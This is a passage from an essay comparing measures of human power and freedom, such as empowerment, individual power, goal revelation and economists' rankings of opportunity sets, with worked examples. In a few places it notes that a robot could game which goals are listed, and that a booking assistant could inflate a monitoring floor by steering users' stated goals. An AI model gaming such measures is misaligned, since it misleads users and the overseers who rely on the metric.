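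With an exponent of 2, however, the person with the jamming handles scores 0 bits, the same as someone whose every door leads to the kitchen, even though only the former has any choice. An exponent of 1 would give them different scores but would violate the reliability axiom.

In the last row, every capability is zero, so the score is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. With coverage, the starting room would be a goal the person has already attained, and the score would be 0 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop coverage and accept that the score can be minus infinity. They use individual power to derive a lower bound on goal revelation, which is how much the course of events reveals about a person's goal.

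### Why individual power exceeds empowerment, and when it doesn't

Heitzig and Potham prove that, with an exponent of 1, individual power is at least as high as empowerment when the person makes a single choice, each possible outcome is a separate goal, and the person always takes the action most likely to attain their goal.

Empowerment can't exceed individual power. As in the previous section, we can treat empowerment as the worst-case error of the best possible forecast. Let $Z$ be the sum, over all outcomes, of the person's best chance of reaching each one, so that individual power is $\log_2 Z$. Suppose a forecast gives each outcome a probability equal to its best chance divided by $Z$. No action can make an outcome more likely than its best chance, so the true probability is never more than $Z$ times the forecast probability. The forecast's error is the average logarithm of the true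 probability divided by the forecast probability, so it is at most $\log_2 Z$ whatever the person does. The best forecast does at least as well, so empowerment is also at most $\log_2 Z$.

In the room with unreliable doors, $Z$ is 2.8 and the forecast gives each room a probability of 0.25. The intended room's true probability is 2.8 times the forecast, and each of the others is 0.4 times the forecast. Individual power is the logarithm of the larger ratio, or 1.485 bits. Empowerment is the average logarithm, $0.7 \times 1.485 - 0.3 \times 1.322 \approx 0.643$ bits. Empowerment is lower because, unlike individual power, it penalizes results that would mislead an observer.

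With an exponent $\zeta$ above 1, individual power is an upper bound on the largest possible value of the mutual information minus $(\zeta - 1)$ times the uncertainty about the outcome once the action is known. For the unreliable doors and an exponent of 2, this value is $0.643 - 1.357 = -0.714$ bits, while individual power is 0.971 bits. With exponents above 1, individual power can also be lower than ordinary empowerment, as it is for the jamming handles. For choices that take several steps, Heitzig and Potham only conjecture that similar relations hold.

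The inequality also fails when the person makes mistakes. Heitzig and Potham often model people as *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that they are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so. If one of $k$ doors leads to the room the person wants, they choose it with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}$$

where $\beta$ measures how rational they are. With four reliable doors and $\beta = 1$, the person chooses correctly only 48% of the time, so their individual power with an exponent of 1 is 0.93 bits. Their empowerment is still 2 bits, because it doesn't depend on how they actually choose. This is an advantage of individual power if we want to know what people can achieve in practice, but it also makes the score depend on how accurately $\beta$ describes them.

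### Who lists the goals?

The coverage rule allows almost any list of goals. A list with a single goal that contains every state would satisfy it, and everyone would then have 0 bits. The formula also gives every listed goal equal weight. Berlin thought the extent of a person's liberty depends partly on how much each possibility matters in their plan of life, but the formula can reflect this only through the choice of which goals to list.

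Splitting a goal in two can change the score even though the room and the person stay the same. Suppose each door still leads to the intended room 70% of the time, and a modeller replaces "in the library" with "in the front of the library" and "in the back of the library", making five goals in total. If the person can choose which half to enter, each goal has a capability of 0.7, and individual power with an exponent of 2 rises from 0.971 to 1.293 bits. If chance decides which half they end up in, individual power falls from 0.971 to 0.778 bits.

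The increase is reasonable if the person cares which half they are in. But a modeller can get the same increase without describing any new option. "In the library" and "in the library or on the Moon" are different sets of states, so both can be on the list. If the Moon is out of reach, the person has a capability of 0.7 for each, and the score again rises to 1.293 bits. The axiom about unreachable goals doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to goals that are entirely out of reach.

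Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can distort the measure if, by mistake or manipulation, it includes many more variations of some goals than of others, or makes some goals much broader. They answer in part that goals about states of the world are simple enough for a robot to derive from what language models have learned about human goals in general. The robot would then need no data about a particular person's goals, so a wrong model of those goals couldn't mislead it.

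They also suggest removing the choice altogether by making each state a goal of its own. If the person aims for one next state at a time, the sum inside the logarithm then follows a recursion:

$$2^{I_h(s)} = 1 + \gamma_h^{\zeta} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \text{aiming for } s')^{\zeta}\; 2^{I_h(s')}$$

The 1 stands for the current state, which the person has already reached. For the unreliable doors, with no discount and an exponent of 2, the right-hand side is $1 + 4 \times 0.49 = 2.96$, which gives 1.57 bits.

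Limiting each goal to a single state prevents anyone from adding the Moon to the library, but it makes the goals depend on the level of detail in the world model. A model that distinguishes eight positions in the library gives a higher score than one that treats it as a single state, provided the person can choose between the positions. Heitzig and Potham had themselves rejected single-state goals for complex worlds in 2025, partly because such goals would not work well when someone refines the model.

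Making every state a goal also creates a problem. Capability is the chance of attaining a goal while pursuing it, so it includes goals that the person would attain anyway. For example, a passenger locked in a train that will stop at ten stations, whatever the passenger does, is certain to reach ten states, one for each station. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an exponent of 2, the passenger has zero empowerment but about 3.3 bits of individual power, compared with 2.3 bits for a person with four reliable doors under the same rules.

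One option in the 2025 version avoids this result by arranging the goals so that every possible course of events fulfils exactly one. The whole journey would then count as a single goal, and the passenger would have 0 bits. This seems a better rule than coverage for measuring control, but someone still has to decide which courses of events count as the same goal.

Heitzig and Potham also propose weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and updating these weights as the robot learns. This would stop obscure goals from counting as much as common ones. But it would also bring back much of the guessing about people's actual goals that the measure was designed to avoid.

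The list matters even more if the robot that tries to increase the score also influences which goals are listed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a robot can game this choice, and they study the problem and a possible fix in a separate manuscript.

### The person in the model

The policy that determines capability comes from a model of the person. In Heitzig and Potham's example model, people sometimes act from habit and otherwise choose in a Boltzmann-rational way, based on what they expect others to do. These details can change the result considerably. With an exponent of 1, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 3 increases individual power from 0.93 to 1.80 bits for the same four reliable doors.

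The 2025 version made the deliberately unrealistic assumption that people plan for the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham said they chose this to give the robot a reason to make binding commitments, which would raise people's scores. That may be a good way to design a robot, but it makes the score a less reliable measure of what people can do. The 2026 version leaves the model of human behaviour open, so a modeller can use a more realistic one.

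Heitzig and Potham warn that training the world model could produce convenient but inaccurate models of people and lists of goals, leading to "wishful thinking". They call for independent researchers to look for such failures.

The model is hard to check against behaviour because capability depends on what a person would do if they had each goal on the list. Records of the library-goer show how they act when they want to go to the library. Estimating their capability for the workshop requires predicting how they would act on a goal they may never have had, and ordinary records can't test that prediction.

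## When do influence and goal attainment come apart?

Records of what a person did can't show how they would have pursued goals they never had, but they may show which goal they were pursuing. An observer could watch someone in the four-door room and try to work out which room they wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the average number of bits the observer learns *goal revelation*. They use it to connect empowerment, which is defined without goals, with individual power, which combines a person's chances of attaining each goal on a list.

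The person has one of $N$ goals, $G$, and keeps it for a fixed number of steps. Beforehand, the observer considers all $N$ goals equally likely. The observer then sees the trajectory $\xi$, the sequence of states that results. Goal revelation is

$$\text{Rev}(s) = I(G;\xi \mid s) = H(G \mid s) - H(G \mid \xi, s)$$

and it can't exceed $\log_2 N$. With four reliable doors, a person who always takes the door to the room they want reveals 2 bits. A person who rolls a die whatever they want reveals nothing. The measure compares behaviour across goals, so a single trip to the library has no revelation score of its own. The definition also ignores whether the person got what they wanted.

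### The chain of bounds

The main theorem puts four quantities in order:

$$B(s) \;\le\; \text{Rev}(s) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s)$$

$B$ is a lower bound calculated from individual power. The third quantity is the directed information that the person's actual behaviour generates, which counts only the influence of actions on later states. The last is closed-loop empowerment.

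The floor comes from Fano's inequality, a result from the early 1950s that limits how uncertain someone can be about a message if they usually guess it correctly. Suppose the observer guesses that the person wanted whichever goal they attained. This guess is right every time the person succeeds, so it is right at least as often as the person's average capability. That average is at least $2^{I_h}/N$, where $I_h$ is individual power, so the observer's error rate is at most $\varepsilon = 1 - 2^{I_h}/N$. The remaining uncertainty has two parts: whether the guess is wrong, and if so, which of the other $N-1$ goals is the right one. Subtracting both from the initial uncertainty gives

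$$B(s) = \log_2 N - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \log_2 (N-1)$$

where $h(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is higher than the error rate of random guessing, $B$ is zero.

Here are all the quantities for the four-door room, in bits, with an exponent of 1 for individual power:

| Situation | Individual power | Floor | Goal revelation | Directed information | Empowerment |
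| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four reliable doors | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each door leads to the intended room with probability 0.7 | 1.485 | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Every handle jams half the time | 1 | 0.208 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reliable doors, but the person picks the right one only 48% of the time | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 2 | 2 |
| Labels shuffled, and the person trusts them | −∞ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

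Only the lower bound derived from individual power is certain to lie below the other quantities in the chain. Individual power itself is not part of the chain, and in the second row it is more than twice the empowerment, which Heitzig and Potham's comparison of the two measures allows.

The floor on revelation rises with individual power and reaches $\log_2 N$ when every goal is certain to be attained, but revelation can fall as individual power rises. Replacing the jamming handles with the 70% doors raises individual power from 1 to 1.485 bits and lowers revelation from 1 bit to 0.643. For the jamming handles, the floor is far below the actual revelation because Fano's inequality allows for failures that look like success at another goal, but a jam is easy to recognise.

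The floor also requires that no trajectory attain more than one goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ensure this by counting only the first listed goal that the person reaches. Someone who has to walk through the kitchen to get to the library then counts as having reached the kitchen but not the library, which lowers the floor further.

The step from revelation to directed information relies on the fact that a person's goal can affect the world only through their actions. If the person never reacted to anything, this would be enough, because passing a message through an intermediate stage can't add information about it. It isn't enough when the person reacts to the world. Tatikonda and Mitter, in *The Capacity of Channels with Feedback*, quote James Massey's warning that "statistical dependence, unlike causality, has no inherent directivity". In a counterexample from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues,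 the world moves at random and the person's only action is to report whether the first state matches their goal. An observer can learn nothing about the goal from the state alone, but can learn something from the state and the report together, so the action is not a simple relay between the goal and the world.

We can avoid the difficulty by treating the person as choosing a whole strategy at the start, a rule that gives an action for every possible history. Tatikonda and Mitter prove that the mutual information between the strategy and what follows equals the directed information from the actions. The goal influences the choice of strategy, the strategy influences the world, and nothing later can change that choice, so the trajectory can't carry more information about the goal than about the strategy. Massey had used a similar argument for messages. According to *Directed Information* (Tsur,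 Sabag and colleagues, 2026), Massey showed that the maximum directed information limits how fast anyone can send messages over a channel with feedback.

The last step follows from the definition of empowerment as the maximum directed information over all ways of acting that react only to the past. The person's actual behaviour, averaged over the goals they might have, is one of these ways, so its directed information can't exceed empowerment.

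### Why directed information doesn't measure control

Directed information may look like the best candidate for the control that a person actually exercises, since it concerns real behaviour and runs in the right direction. But it splits into two parts:

$$I(A \to \xi \mid s) = \text{Rev}(s) + I(A \to \xi \mid G, s)$$

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the second part *goal-blind influence*. It comes from variation in the person's actions that affects the world but isn't explained by their goal, such as mistakes, experiments and coin tosses. In the fourth row of the table, the person's errors account for 1.83 of the 2 bits of directed information. If the person learned to pick the right door every time, the total would still be 2 bits.

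Suppose someone wants to cross a windy bridge, like the one in Tiomkin and colleagues' simulation, and corrects for every gust according to a fixed rule with no randomness. An observer who knows their goal and rule can predict every action from what has happened so far. The directed information is therefore zero, as it is for any agent that follows such a rule, even though only the corrections keep the person from falling into the water. It would be positive for someone who wandered about at random on the same bridge.

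Directed information measures variation in a person's actions, and a skilled person's actions may not vary once we know their goal. When the observer doesn't know the goal, this person's directed information equals their goal revelation, because only the goal can vary. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that maximising directed information and pursuing a goal are opposite activities, since the first requires randomness and the second tends to eliminate it.

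A person's directed information can be far below their empowerment because they have few goals. Someone with four possible goals needs at most 2 bits of influence to pursue any of them, whatever the environment offers. If their empowerment is 20 bits, the 18 or more bits they don't use aren't evidence of poor choices or lost control.

Revelation can fall short of $\log_2 N$ for two reasons. The first is that different goals may lead to the same behaviour, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call *aliasing*. If the four goals are to visit the kitchen, visit the bedroom, read a novel and read an atlas, the last two both lead to the library door, so an observer who sees only which room the person enters can learn at most 1.5 bits. The second is *ambiguity*, where different behaviour produces trajectories that look alike. With the 70% doors, ambiguity accounts for all 1.357 missing bits. More reliable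 doors would reduce ambiguity but not aliasing.

### A board of useless switches

Each quantity in the chain can be large while the one below it is zero. To show this for empowerment and revelation, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person in a hub with doors to four rooms and a board of seven switches. The person's goals are to enter each room. A robot decides whether the doors or the switches respond, and the person has three steps.

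If the robot activates the switches, then at each step the person can flip one of the seven switches or leave them all alone, which gives eight distinguishable options. Three steps give $8^3 = 512$ different trajectories, so empowerment is $\log_2 512 = 9$ bits. If the robot activates the doors, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one. That gives $4 \times 3 + 1 = 13$ trajectories, so empowerment is $\log_2 13 \approx 3.70$ bits.

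| What responds | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Chance of attaining each goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The switches | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| The doors | 3.70 | 2 | 1 |

With the switches active, a person who tries to enter a room stays in the hub whichever room they want, so we can't infer their preference from the trajectory. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would still choose the switches. Adding switches or steps can make the difference in empowerment as large as we like, and a few are enough to reverse the ranking. Two switches already give $3\log_2 3 \approx 4.75$ bits.

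The result also holds without counting whole trajectories, which gives credit for the timing and order of actions. Under the 2005 definition, which counts only final states, the person can leave the board in 64 different arrangements, or 6 bits. With the doors active, they can end up in five places, or 2.32 bits.

The person could also use the board to signal which room they want, but this would reveal at most 2 bits and would not open the doors.

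A defender of empowerment could reply that the switches are useless only because nobody listed them as a goal. If the person wanted to make a particular pattern on the board, the robot would be right to activate it. This is a fair point, and it is why a measure without goals is useful. But people often don't care about the details of their surroundings. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, we care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust is. The number of distinguishable trajectories can grow exponentially with the number of steps, while the number of outcomes that anyone cares about usually doesn't. Over long horizons, empowerment may therefore consist mostly of influence over details that don't matter to the person.

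### Swapped labels

Revelation can also be high when attainment is zero. Suppose an interface has two buttons, one for each of two goals. Pressing a button achieves the goal on its label 90% of the time, and failures look the same whichever button the person pressed. An observer learns the person's goal in 90% of cases and nothing in the rest, so revelation is 0.9 bits.

Now someone swaps the labels, and the person still trusts them. When they want one goal, they get the other 90% of the time. An observer who knows about the swap can infer the person's goal as well as before, so revelation is still 0.9 bits. The chance of attaining each goal falls from 0.9 to 0, and the floor falls from 0.531 bits to 0.

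Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this for any number of goals, provided that pursuing one goal never brought about another before the swap. So no calculation based on revelation alone can guarantee any level of attainment. The same is true of every other measure that doesn't change when the outcomes of different goals are swapped.

This problem had already come up with a real interface. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) wanted to train interfaces such as prosthetic limbs without knowing what the user was trying to do. They scored each interface by the mutual information between the user's commands and the changes that followed. The score's rank correlation with task completion averaged 0.43 across a variety of tasks, and maximising the score produced a new interface from scratch in under 30 minutes of use. But they recognised, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report, that randomly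 reassigning the keys leaves the score unchanged. To address this, they added a second term, assuming that people give noisier commands when an interface is unintuitive.

The swap is less serious if the user can learn. Someone who noticed it could press the other button and again succeed 90% of the time. No relabelling would help if revelation were zero. High revelation with low attainment may therefore mean that the user can overcome the problem with practice. The theorem assumes that behaviour stays fixed, which is realistic for a new user or for one who sees the outcome too late to connect it with the button.

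When an agent invents its own skills, swapping their labels does no harm. A robot can exchange the names of skills "3" and "5" and work just as well, so skill-learning methods can safely ignore the issue. However, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, showed that skills learned by maximising mutual information aren't optimal for every reward function, although they can be the best starting point for adapting to the worst-case reward function. An assistant that uses the same kind of score for a person's goals has a further problem, because the person cares which outcome goes with which goal.

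### Agreement in random environments

The switches and labels were constructed deliberately, so they don't show how often the measures disagree in ordinary cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In every state, a simulated person chose one of eight actions, which led to one of five outcomes, any of which could be the goal. The program drew the outcome probabilities for each action at random, with every combination equally likely. The person always took the action most likely to attain their goal.

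On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of revelation and a floor of 0.274 bits. Most of the influence available in these environments was therefore useful for pursuing goals, and the floor was a little over half of the revelation. The observer began with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal. Of these, 1.69 remained because outcomes were noisy, and another 0.14 because two goals sometimes had the same best action.

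The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest revelation in 57.8% of environments, and the state with the highest floor did in 41.8%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, which slightly understates the agreement, because two unrelated scores would agree on the best of 50 states only 2% of the time. On average, the state with the highest floor had higher revelation than about 96% of the states in its environment. Agreement weakened as the environments grew. The rank correlation between empowerment and revelation fell from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

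These figures are probably too favorable, as the researchers warn. Every outcome was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches, and the person knew what each action did, so there were no swapped labels. Everything also happened in a single step, so irrelevant influence had no time to accumulate. The simulation shows that the measures can rank states differently even without either problem, but not how often they would do so around a real person, where both may occur.

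### What interaction logs would have to contain

The floor $B$ is hard to estimate for a deployed system because it depends on how likely people would be to attain goals they may never have had. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a second, the *satisfaction floor*, which uses only what happened and allows goals to overlap. For example, a traveller may want the cheapest flight or one that lands before noon, and one booking can satisfy both.

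It needs two averages. The first, $\bar{P}$, is how often people attain the goal they are pursuing. The second, $\bar{K}$, is how many of the $N$ listed goals a trajectory satisfies, whether or not the person wanted them. A goal picked at random from the list would then be satisfied with probability $q = \bar{K}/N$, and

$$\text{Rev}(s) \;\ge\; \bar{P}\log_2\frac{\bar{P}}{q} + (1-\bar{P})\log_2\frac{1-\bar{P}}{1-q}$$

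The right-hand side measures how far the success rate is from the rate expected by chance. Suppose a booking assistant's users have eight possible goals and succeed 80% of the time, and the average booking satisfies two of those goals. The chance rate is then 25% and the floor is 0.96 bits. If the average booking satisfied four goals, the floor would fall to 0.28 bits at the same success rate, because success would be weaker evidence that the outcome depended on what the users wanted. For the passenger on a locked train that stops at all ten stations, both rates are 100% and the floor is zero. This is more sensible than the 3.3 bits of individual power the passenger had when every state counted as a goal.

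However, the formula measures distance from chance in either direction. For the working two-button interface, the success rate is 90%, the chance rate is 45% and the satisfaction floor is 0.65 bits. After the swap, the success rate falls to zero and the chance rate stays at 45%, but the floor rises to 0.86 bits. An analyst who tracked only the floor would think the swap had improved matters. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that the sign of $\bar{P} - q$ shows the direction, so anyone who uses the floor to monitor people's power should report both rates with it.

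To estimate the floor, a company would have to divide its logs into periods in which each user had a single goal. For each period, the logs would have to record which of the listed goals the outcome satisfied. Software can check this for many goals if someone defines them precisely enough. Recording which goal the user was pursuing is likely to be harder. Users could state their goals in advance, but few systems ask them to. Inferring the goal from the outcome would be circular and would make nearly every user look successful. The formula also gives all the listed goals equal weight, so an analyst would have to reweight logs in which some goals are much more common than others.

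With good records, the estimates become more accurate at the usual statistical rate as the number of periods grows. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose the floor as one way to monitor whether the users of a deployed system are gradually losing power. They advise against training the system to increase the floor, because rewarding a system on a measurement corrupts that measurement. For instance, a booking assistant could raise its score by steering users towards stating goals it already knows how to satisfy.

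## How have economists measured freedom of choice?

In the 1950s, the physicist Dennis Gabor and his brother André, an economist, tried to measure freedom from little more than records of what people chose. In *An Essay on the Mathematical Theory of Freedom* (1954, reprinted in 1979), they count something as an alternative only if at least some members of a population choose it. André Gabor's *The Concept of Statistical Freedom and its Application to Social Mobility* (1955) gives the example of a restaurant where nobody orders wine No. 27. If the restaurant turns out to have none, some diners may be annoyed, but on this view they are no less free.

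Varied choices aren't enough, because someone may have forced the variety. Suppose twenty people buy a morning paper, and paper A runs out after the first ten, so the other ten take paper B. The group has split evenly, but only because of the supply. Gabor also scores the group's freedom as zero if supply is unlimited but all the buyers of A are businessmen and all the buyers of B are manual workers, since occupation then predicts every choice. The formula is therefore

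$$\text{freedom} = \text{diversity} \times (1 - \text{dependence})$$

Diversity is zero when everyone chooses the same thing and highest when the group spreads evenly over the options. Dependence is the share of diversity that a chosen list of factors explains. In Gabor's imaginary student election, diversity is 0.42 and the voters' field of study explains 36% of it, which leaves freedom at 0.27. A year later diversity falls to 0.38, but field of study explains only 17% of it, so freedom rises to 0.32.

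Gabor applied this to the social class of 1,907 young men educated in Stockholm. Diversity was 0.542. The men's intelligence scores and their fathers' social class together explained 20.8% of it, which left 0.429. Whether 0.429 is their "freedom" depends on which factors count as restraints. Gabor thought most people would object to the influence of the father's class but not of intelligence.

Adding another factor can never raise the score. Gabor accepts that freedom might disappear with complete knowledge of each man, but replies that nobody will ever know that much. It seems a serious weakness that people's measured freedom depends on how much the investigator knows about them. The measure also gives people a lower score for acting on predictable reasons, much as directed information gives no credit to someone who crosses a windy bridge by a fixed rule.

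In 1979, the Gabors turned to Shannon's entropy in *The Application of Entropy to the Measurement of Social and Economic Freedom*. The philosopher Patrick Suppes made a fuller case for using entropy in *The nature and measurement of freedom* (1996), which measures freedom as the entropy of the shares of people who chose each option. If people spread evenly over $n$ options, the result is $\log_2 n$ bits.

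The popular vote in the American presidential election of 1860, when four candidates had substantial support, had 1.87 bits of freedom by this measure. Johnson's landslide in 1964 had 0.98 bits, only slightly less than the 1.03 bits of the close race in 1960. For choices that people make repeatedly, Suppes uses the entropy of each new choice given the earlier ones. This gives 1.85 bits for a soft-drink market with eight brands and 1.84 for the American car market, divided into four groups of manufacturers. A market where every customer always buys the same brand has zero bits, however many brands it offers.

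One objection is that voters may freely agree. Suppes grants that a 90% victory after an open campaign may reflect real freedom, but he would be surprised if a free process regularly produced such results, and he notes that results are much easier to measure than the process. This is a reasonable defence of treating low entropy as a warning sign, but entropy as a definition of freedom has the same problem as effective empowerment. If everyone in a town chose to go to the library, the town would score zero whether or not they could have gone elsewhere.

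### Three axioms and a count

Later economists mostly asked what people could choose. They call the set of available options an *opportunity set*, or a menu. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, start from three conditions that a ranking of menus might satisfy:

1. *Indifference between no-choice situations.* All menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
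2. *Strict monotonicity.* A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
3. *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change how they compare.

If the ranking is also transitive (when A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C), these conditions imply that one menu offers more freedom than another exactly when it has more options.

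The four-door room shows why. By the first axiom, a person who can enter only the kitchen is as free as one who can enter only the bedroom. By independence, adding the library to both menus keeps them equal, so {kitchen, library} offers as much freedom as {bedroom, library}. The first axiom also ranks {library} and {workshop} equally, and adding the bedroom to both means that {bedroom, library} offers as much freedom as {bedroom, workshop}. Therefore {kitchen, library} offers as much freedom as {bedroom, workshop}, although the two menus share no options. Repeating the argument shows that all menus of the same size offer equal freedom. By the second axiom, {kitchen, library} offers more freedom than {kitchen}, and adding the bedroom to both shows that three options offer more freedom than two. Further additions extend this to menus of any size.

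In a deterministic world, empowerment ranks states in the same order as counting options does, because it is the logarithm of that count. The logarithm also sets the size of the gaps, so going from one option to two adds as much as going from 50 to 100. Pattanaik and Xu's theorem gives only an order. The theorem also assumes that people get whatever they choose, as the economist Walter Bossert pointed out in 2000. If four doors were unreliable, the count would stay at four but empowerment would fall.

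Pattanaik and Xu were critical of their own result, calling counting a "naive principle". *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) reports their objection that, under counting, an extra option must increase freedom even if it isn't relevantly different from the existing ones. The theorem is perhaps best read as a challenge, since anyone who rejects counting must also reject at least one axiom that looked harmless.

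Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the axioms one at a time to find out which was responsible for ranking menus by their number of options. If an extra option may leave freedom unchanged, only one more ranking becomes possible, in which all menus are equal. If, in addition, independence applies only to adding options and not to removing them, the possible rankings count options up to some ceiling and ignore the rest. With a ceiling of three, for example, a fourth option adds nothing. Foster concludes that the first axiom is mainly responsible. It treats being confined to the kitchen as no different from being confined to the library, so only the number of rooms is left to measure.

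### A blue car, a red car and a train

In the standard example of near-identical options, the axiom at fault is independence. Bervoets and Gravel (2006) give a version in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*. Someone who can travel only in a blue car may be as free as someone who can travel only by train, but a choice between a blue car and a red car need not offer as much freedom as a choice between a red car and a train. Independence requires the two choices to offer equal freedom, because the same option, the red car, is added to two equally free menus.

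One remedy is to group similar options and count the groups. Pattanaik and Xu proposed this themselves in 2000, and Suppes had a version for elections, in which two candidates who share the few characteristics that matter are the same type, so an election between them has zero entropy. But grouping treats any two options as either similar or not, so it can't express that a bicycle and a car are more alike than a train and a pair of walking shoes.

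Other economists use numerical distances between options, which requires far more precision than most people could defend. Bervoets and Gravel note that biologists would probably agree that a chimpanzee differs more from a bee than a trout does from a salmon, but not that it differs exactly twice as much. They therefore assume only that pairs of options can be ranked by dissimilarity. Their axioms lead to a rule that compares menus by their two most dissimilar options. If walking and the train are the most dissimilar pair, a traveller who can choose only between them has as diverse a menu as one who can also take a car or a bicycle. Bervoets and Gravel admit that this is counterintuitive, and suggest breaking ties by comparing the next most dissimilar pairs.

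It isn't clear that any rule of this sort can satisfy everyone. In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, Van Hees (2004) looked for rankings that respond to diversity without using preferences. Every proposal examined in the paper led to an impossibility result, meaning no ranking could meet all the stated conditions.

Empowerment can treat similarity as a matter of degree if the agent's sensors are noisy. Suppose a traveller can choose a red car, a blue car or a train, and the choice is visible only to a sensor that mistakes each car for the other one time in ten but always recognises the train. The capacity is then 0.53 bits for the two cars, 1 bit for the red car and the train, and 1.29 bits for all three. Adding the second car raises the capacity, but by less than a clearly different option would. However, being easy to confuse isn't the same as being similar in a way that matters.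 With a perfect sensor, the two cars again count as fully distinct, though the choice of colour is no more important than before.

### Options that nobody would want

Counting also ignores how good the options are. Amartya Sen compared a menu of three options that are "bad", "awful" and "dismal" with a menu of three that are "great", "terrific" and "wonderful". The two menus offer equal freedom by Pattanaik and Xu's rule, which Sen found absurd. He argued that we can't judge how free people are without considering what they value and have reason to value.

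Economists can account for quality by valuing a menu by its best option, but this ignores all the other options. Foster imagines a graduate, Jill, whose favourite career is civil engineering. If only the best option matters, she loses nothing when every other career closes to her. Some hybrid measures rank menus by their best options and use the number of options to break ties, or do the reverse. As Foster says, these hybrids look ad hoc without an explanation of why an option that Jill won't choose has any value for her.

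David Kreps offered one in 1979. People often choose a menu before they know what they will want from it, as when they book a restaurant for next week. Kenneth Arrow later turned this into a measure of freedom. If $p_j$ is the probability that the person will have tastes $j$, and $u_j(a)$ is the value of option $a$ given those tastes, the freedom of menu $A$ is

$$U(A) = \sum_j p_j \max_{a \in A} u_j(a)$$

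Foster's example is Kamala, who likes Bollywood films. Some nights she wants dancing and dislikes fights, and on other nights it is the other way round. Three films have the following values for her, and each mood is equally likely:

| Films on offer | Best value in a dancing mood | Best value in a fighting mood | Freedom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dance film | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Balanced film | 0 | 0 | 0 |
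| Fight film | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Dance and balanced | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Balanced and fight | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Dance and fight | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| All three | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Each film is worth the same on its own, but adding the fight film to the dance film is worth more than adding the balanced film. The balanced film adds nothing when the other two are available, because Kamala would never pick it once she knew her mood. If she had to buy the ticket before knowing her mood and wanted to avoid a miserable evening, she would choose the balanced film. So the value of an option depends partly on when the person learns what they want.

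This is the same construction as Turner and colleagues' POWER, with Kamala's moods in place of the reward functions. It also shows that counting options ranks menus correctly when a person's tastes are completely unknown. Suppose there are four rooms, every order of preference among them is equally likely, and a room is worth 1 point plus 1 for each room ranked below it. The best room on a menu of one, two, three or four rooms is then worth 2.5, 3.33, 3.75 or 4 points on average, whichever rooms the menu contains. Usually we know more about a person's tastes, since even a stranger can guess that hardly anyone wants the dismal option.

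### The preferences a person might have

Arrow's formula requires probabilities and comparable values, which are hard to find. Foster's ranking requires neither. Menu A offers at least as much *effective freedom* as menu B if the best option in A is at least as good as the best in B under every preference order the person might turn out to have. If A's best option is better under some of these orders and B's is better under others, the two menus are unranked.

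Foster also shows how to settle the remaining cases by counting the options that a menu *effectively* contains. An option counts, whether or not it is on the menu, if the menu has something the person would like at least as much, whatever their tastes. In Sen's example, everyone prefers each of the three good options to each of the three bad ones, but tastes may otherwise differ in any way. The menu {great} effectively contains four options, great and the three bad ones, so it ranks above {bad, awful, dismal}, which contains only three. The menu {great, terrific} scores five, so adding a second good option still raises the score. When only one preference order is possible, a menu's score depends only on its best option, and when every order is possible, the method reduces to Pattanaik and Xu's count.

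The ranking now depends on which preferences are possible. Using only the person's actual preferences leads to a well-known problem. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) illustrates it with Bob, who wants to be a doctor rather than a farmer. A new government closes the medical schools, and Bob comes to prefer farming. A ranking based on his new preferences shows no loss of freedom, because his favourite career is still open. Most philosophers think people can't become freer just by learning to want what they have.

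Robert Sugden, Pattanaik and Xu, and others therefore proposed using the preferences that a reasonable person in Bob's position might have. Someone could reasonably want to be a doctor, so the closure reduces Bob's freedom whatever he now thinks. Nobody could reasonably prefer a rotten apple to a good one, so being offered rotten apples as well doesn't add to his freedom. But people disagree about what is reasonable, and an official who decides which preferences count has considerable power over whose losses are measured. Constanze Binder suggested deriving the preferences from each person's own deeper values, which avoids some of the disagreement but requires information that people may not have even about themselves.

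Costella thinks this search for reasonable preferences is unnecessary. An option can matter because turning it down lets people express who they are, and Costella argues that a person's ordinary preferences are enough to show which options do this. On that account, a career that Bob would now reject could still contribute to his freedom. The idea is attractive, but it applies to only one of the reasons for valuing freedom.

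Even a perfect list of preferences would cover only what Sen calls the *opportunity aspect* of freedom. The *process aspect* is how the choice comes about. Jill might become a teacher because a village chief pressed her to, or because an official chose for her. Foster points out that this may change our judgement of her situation even if she would have chosen teaching anyway.

### What people count as freedom

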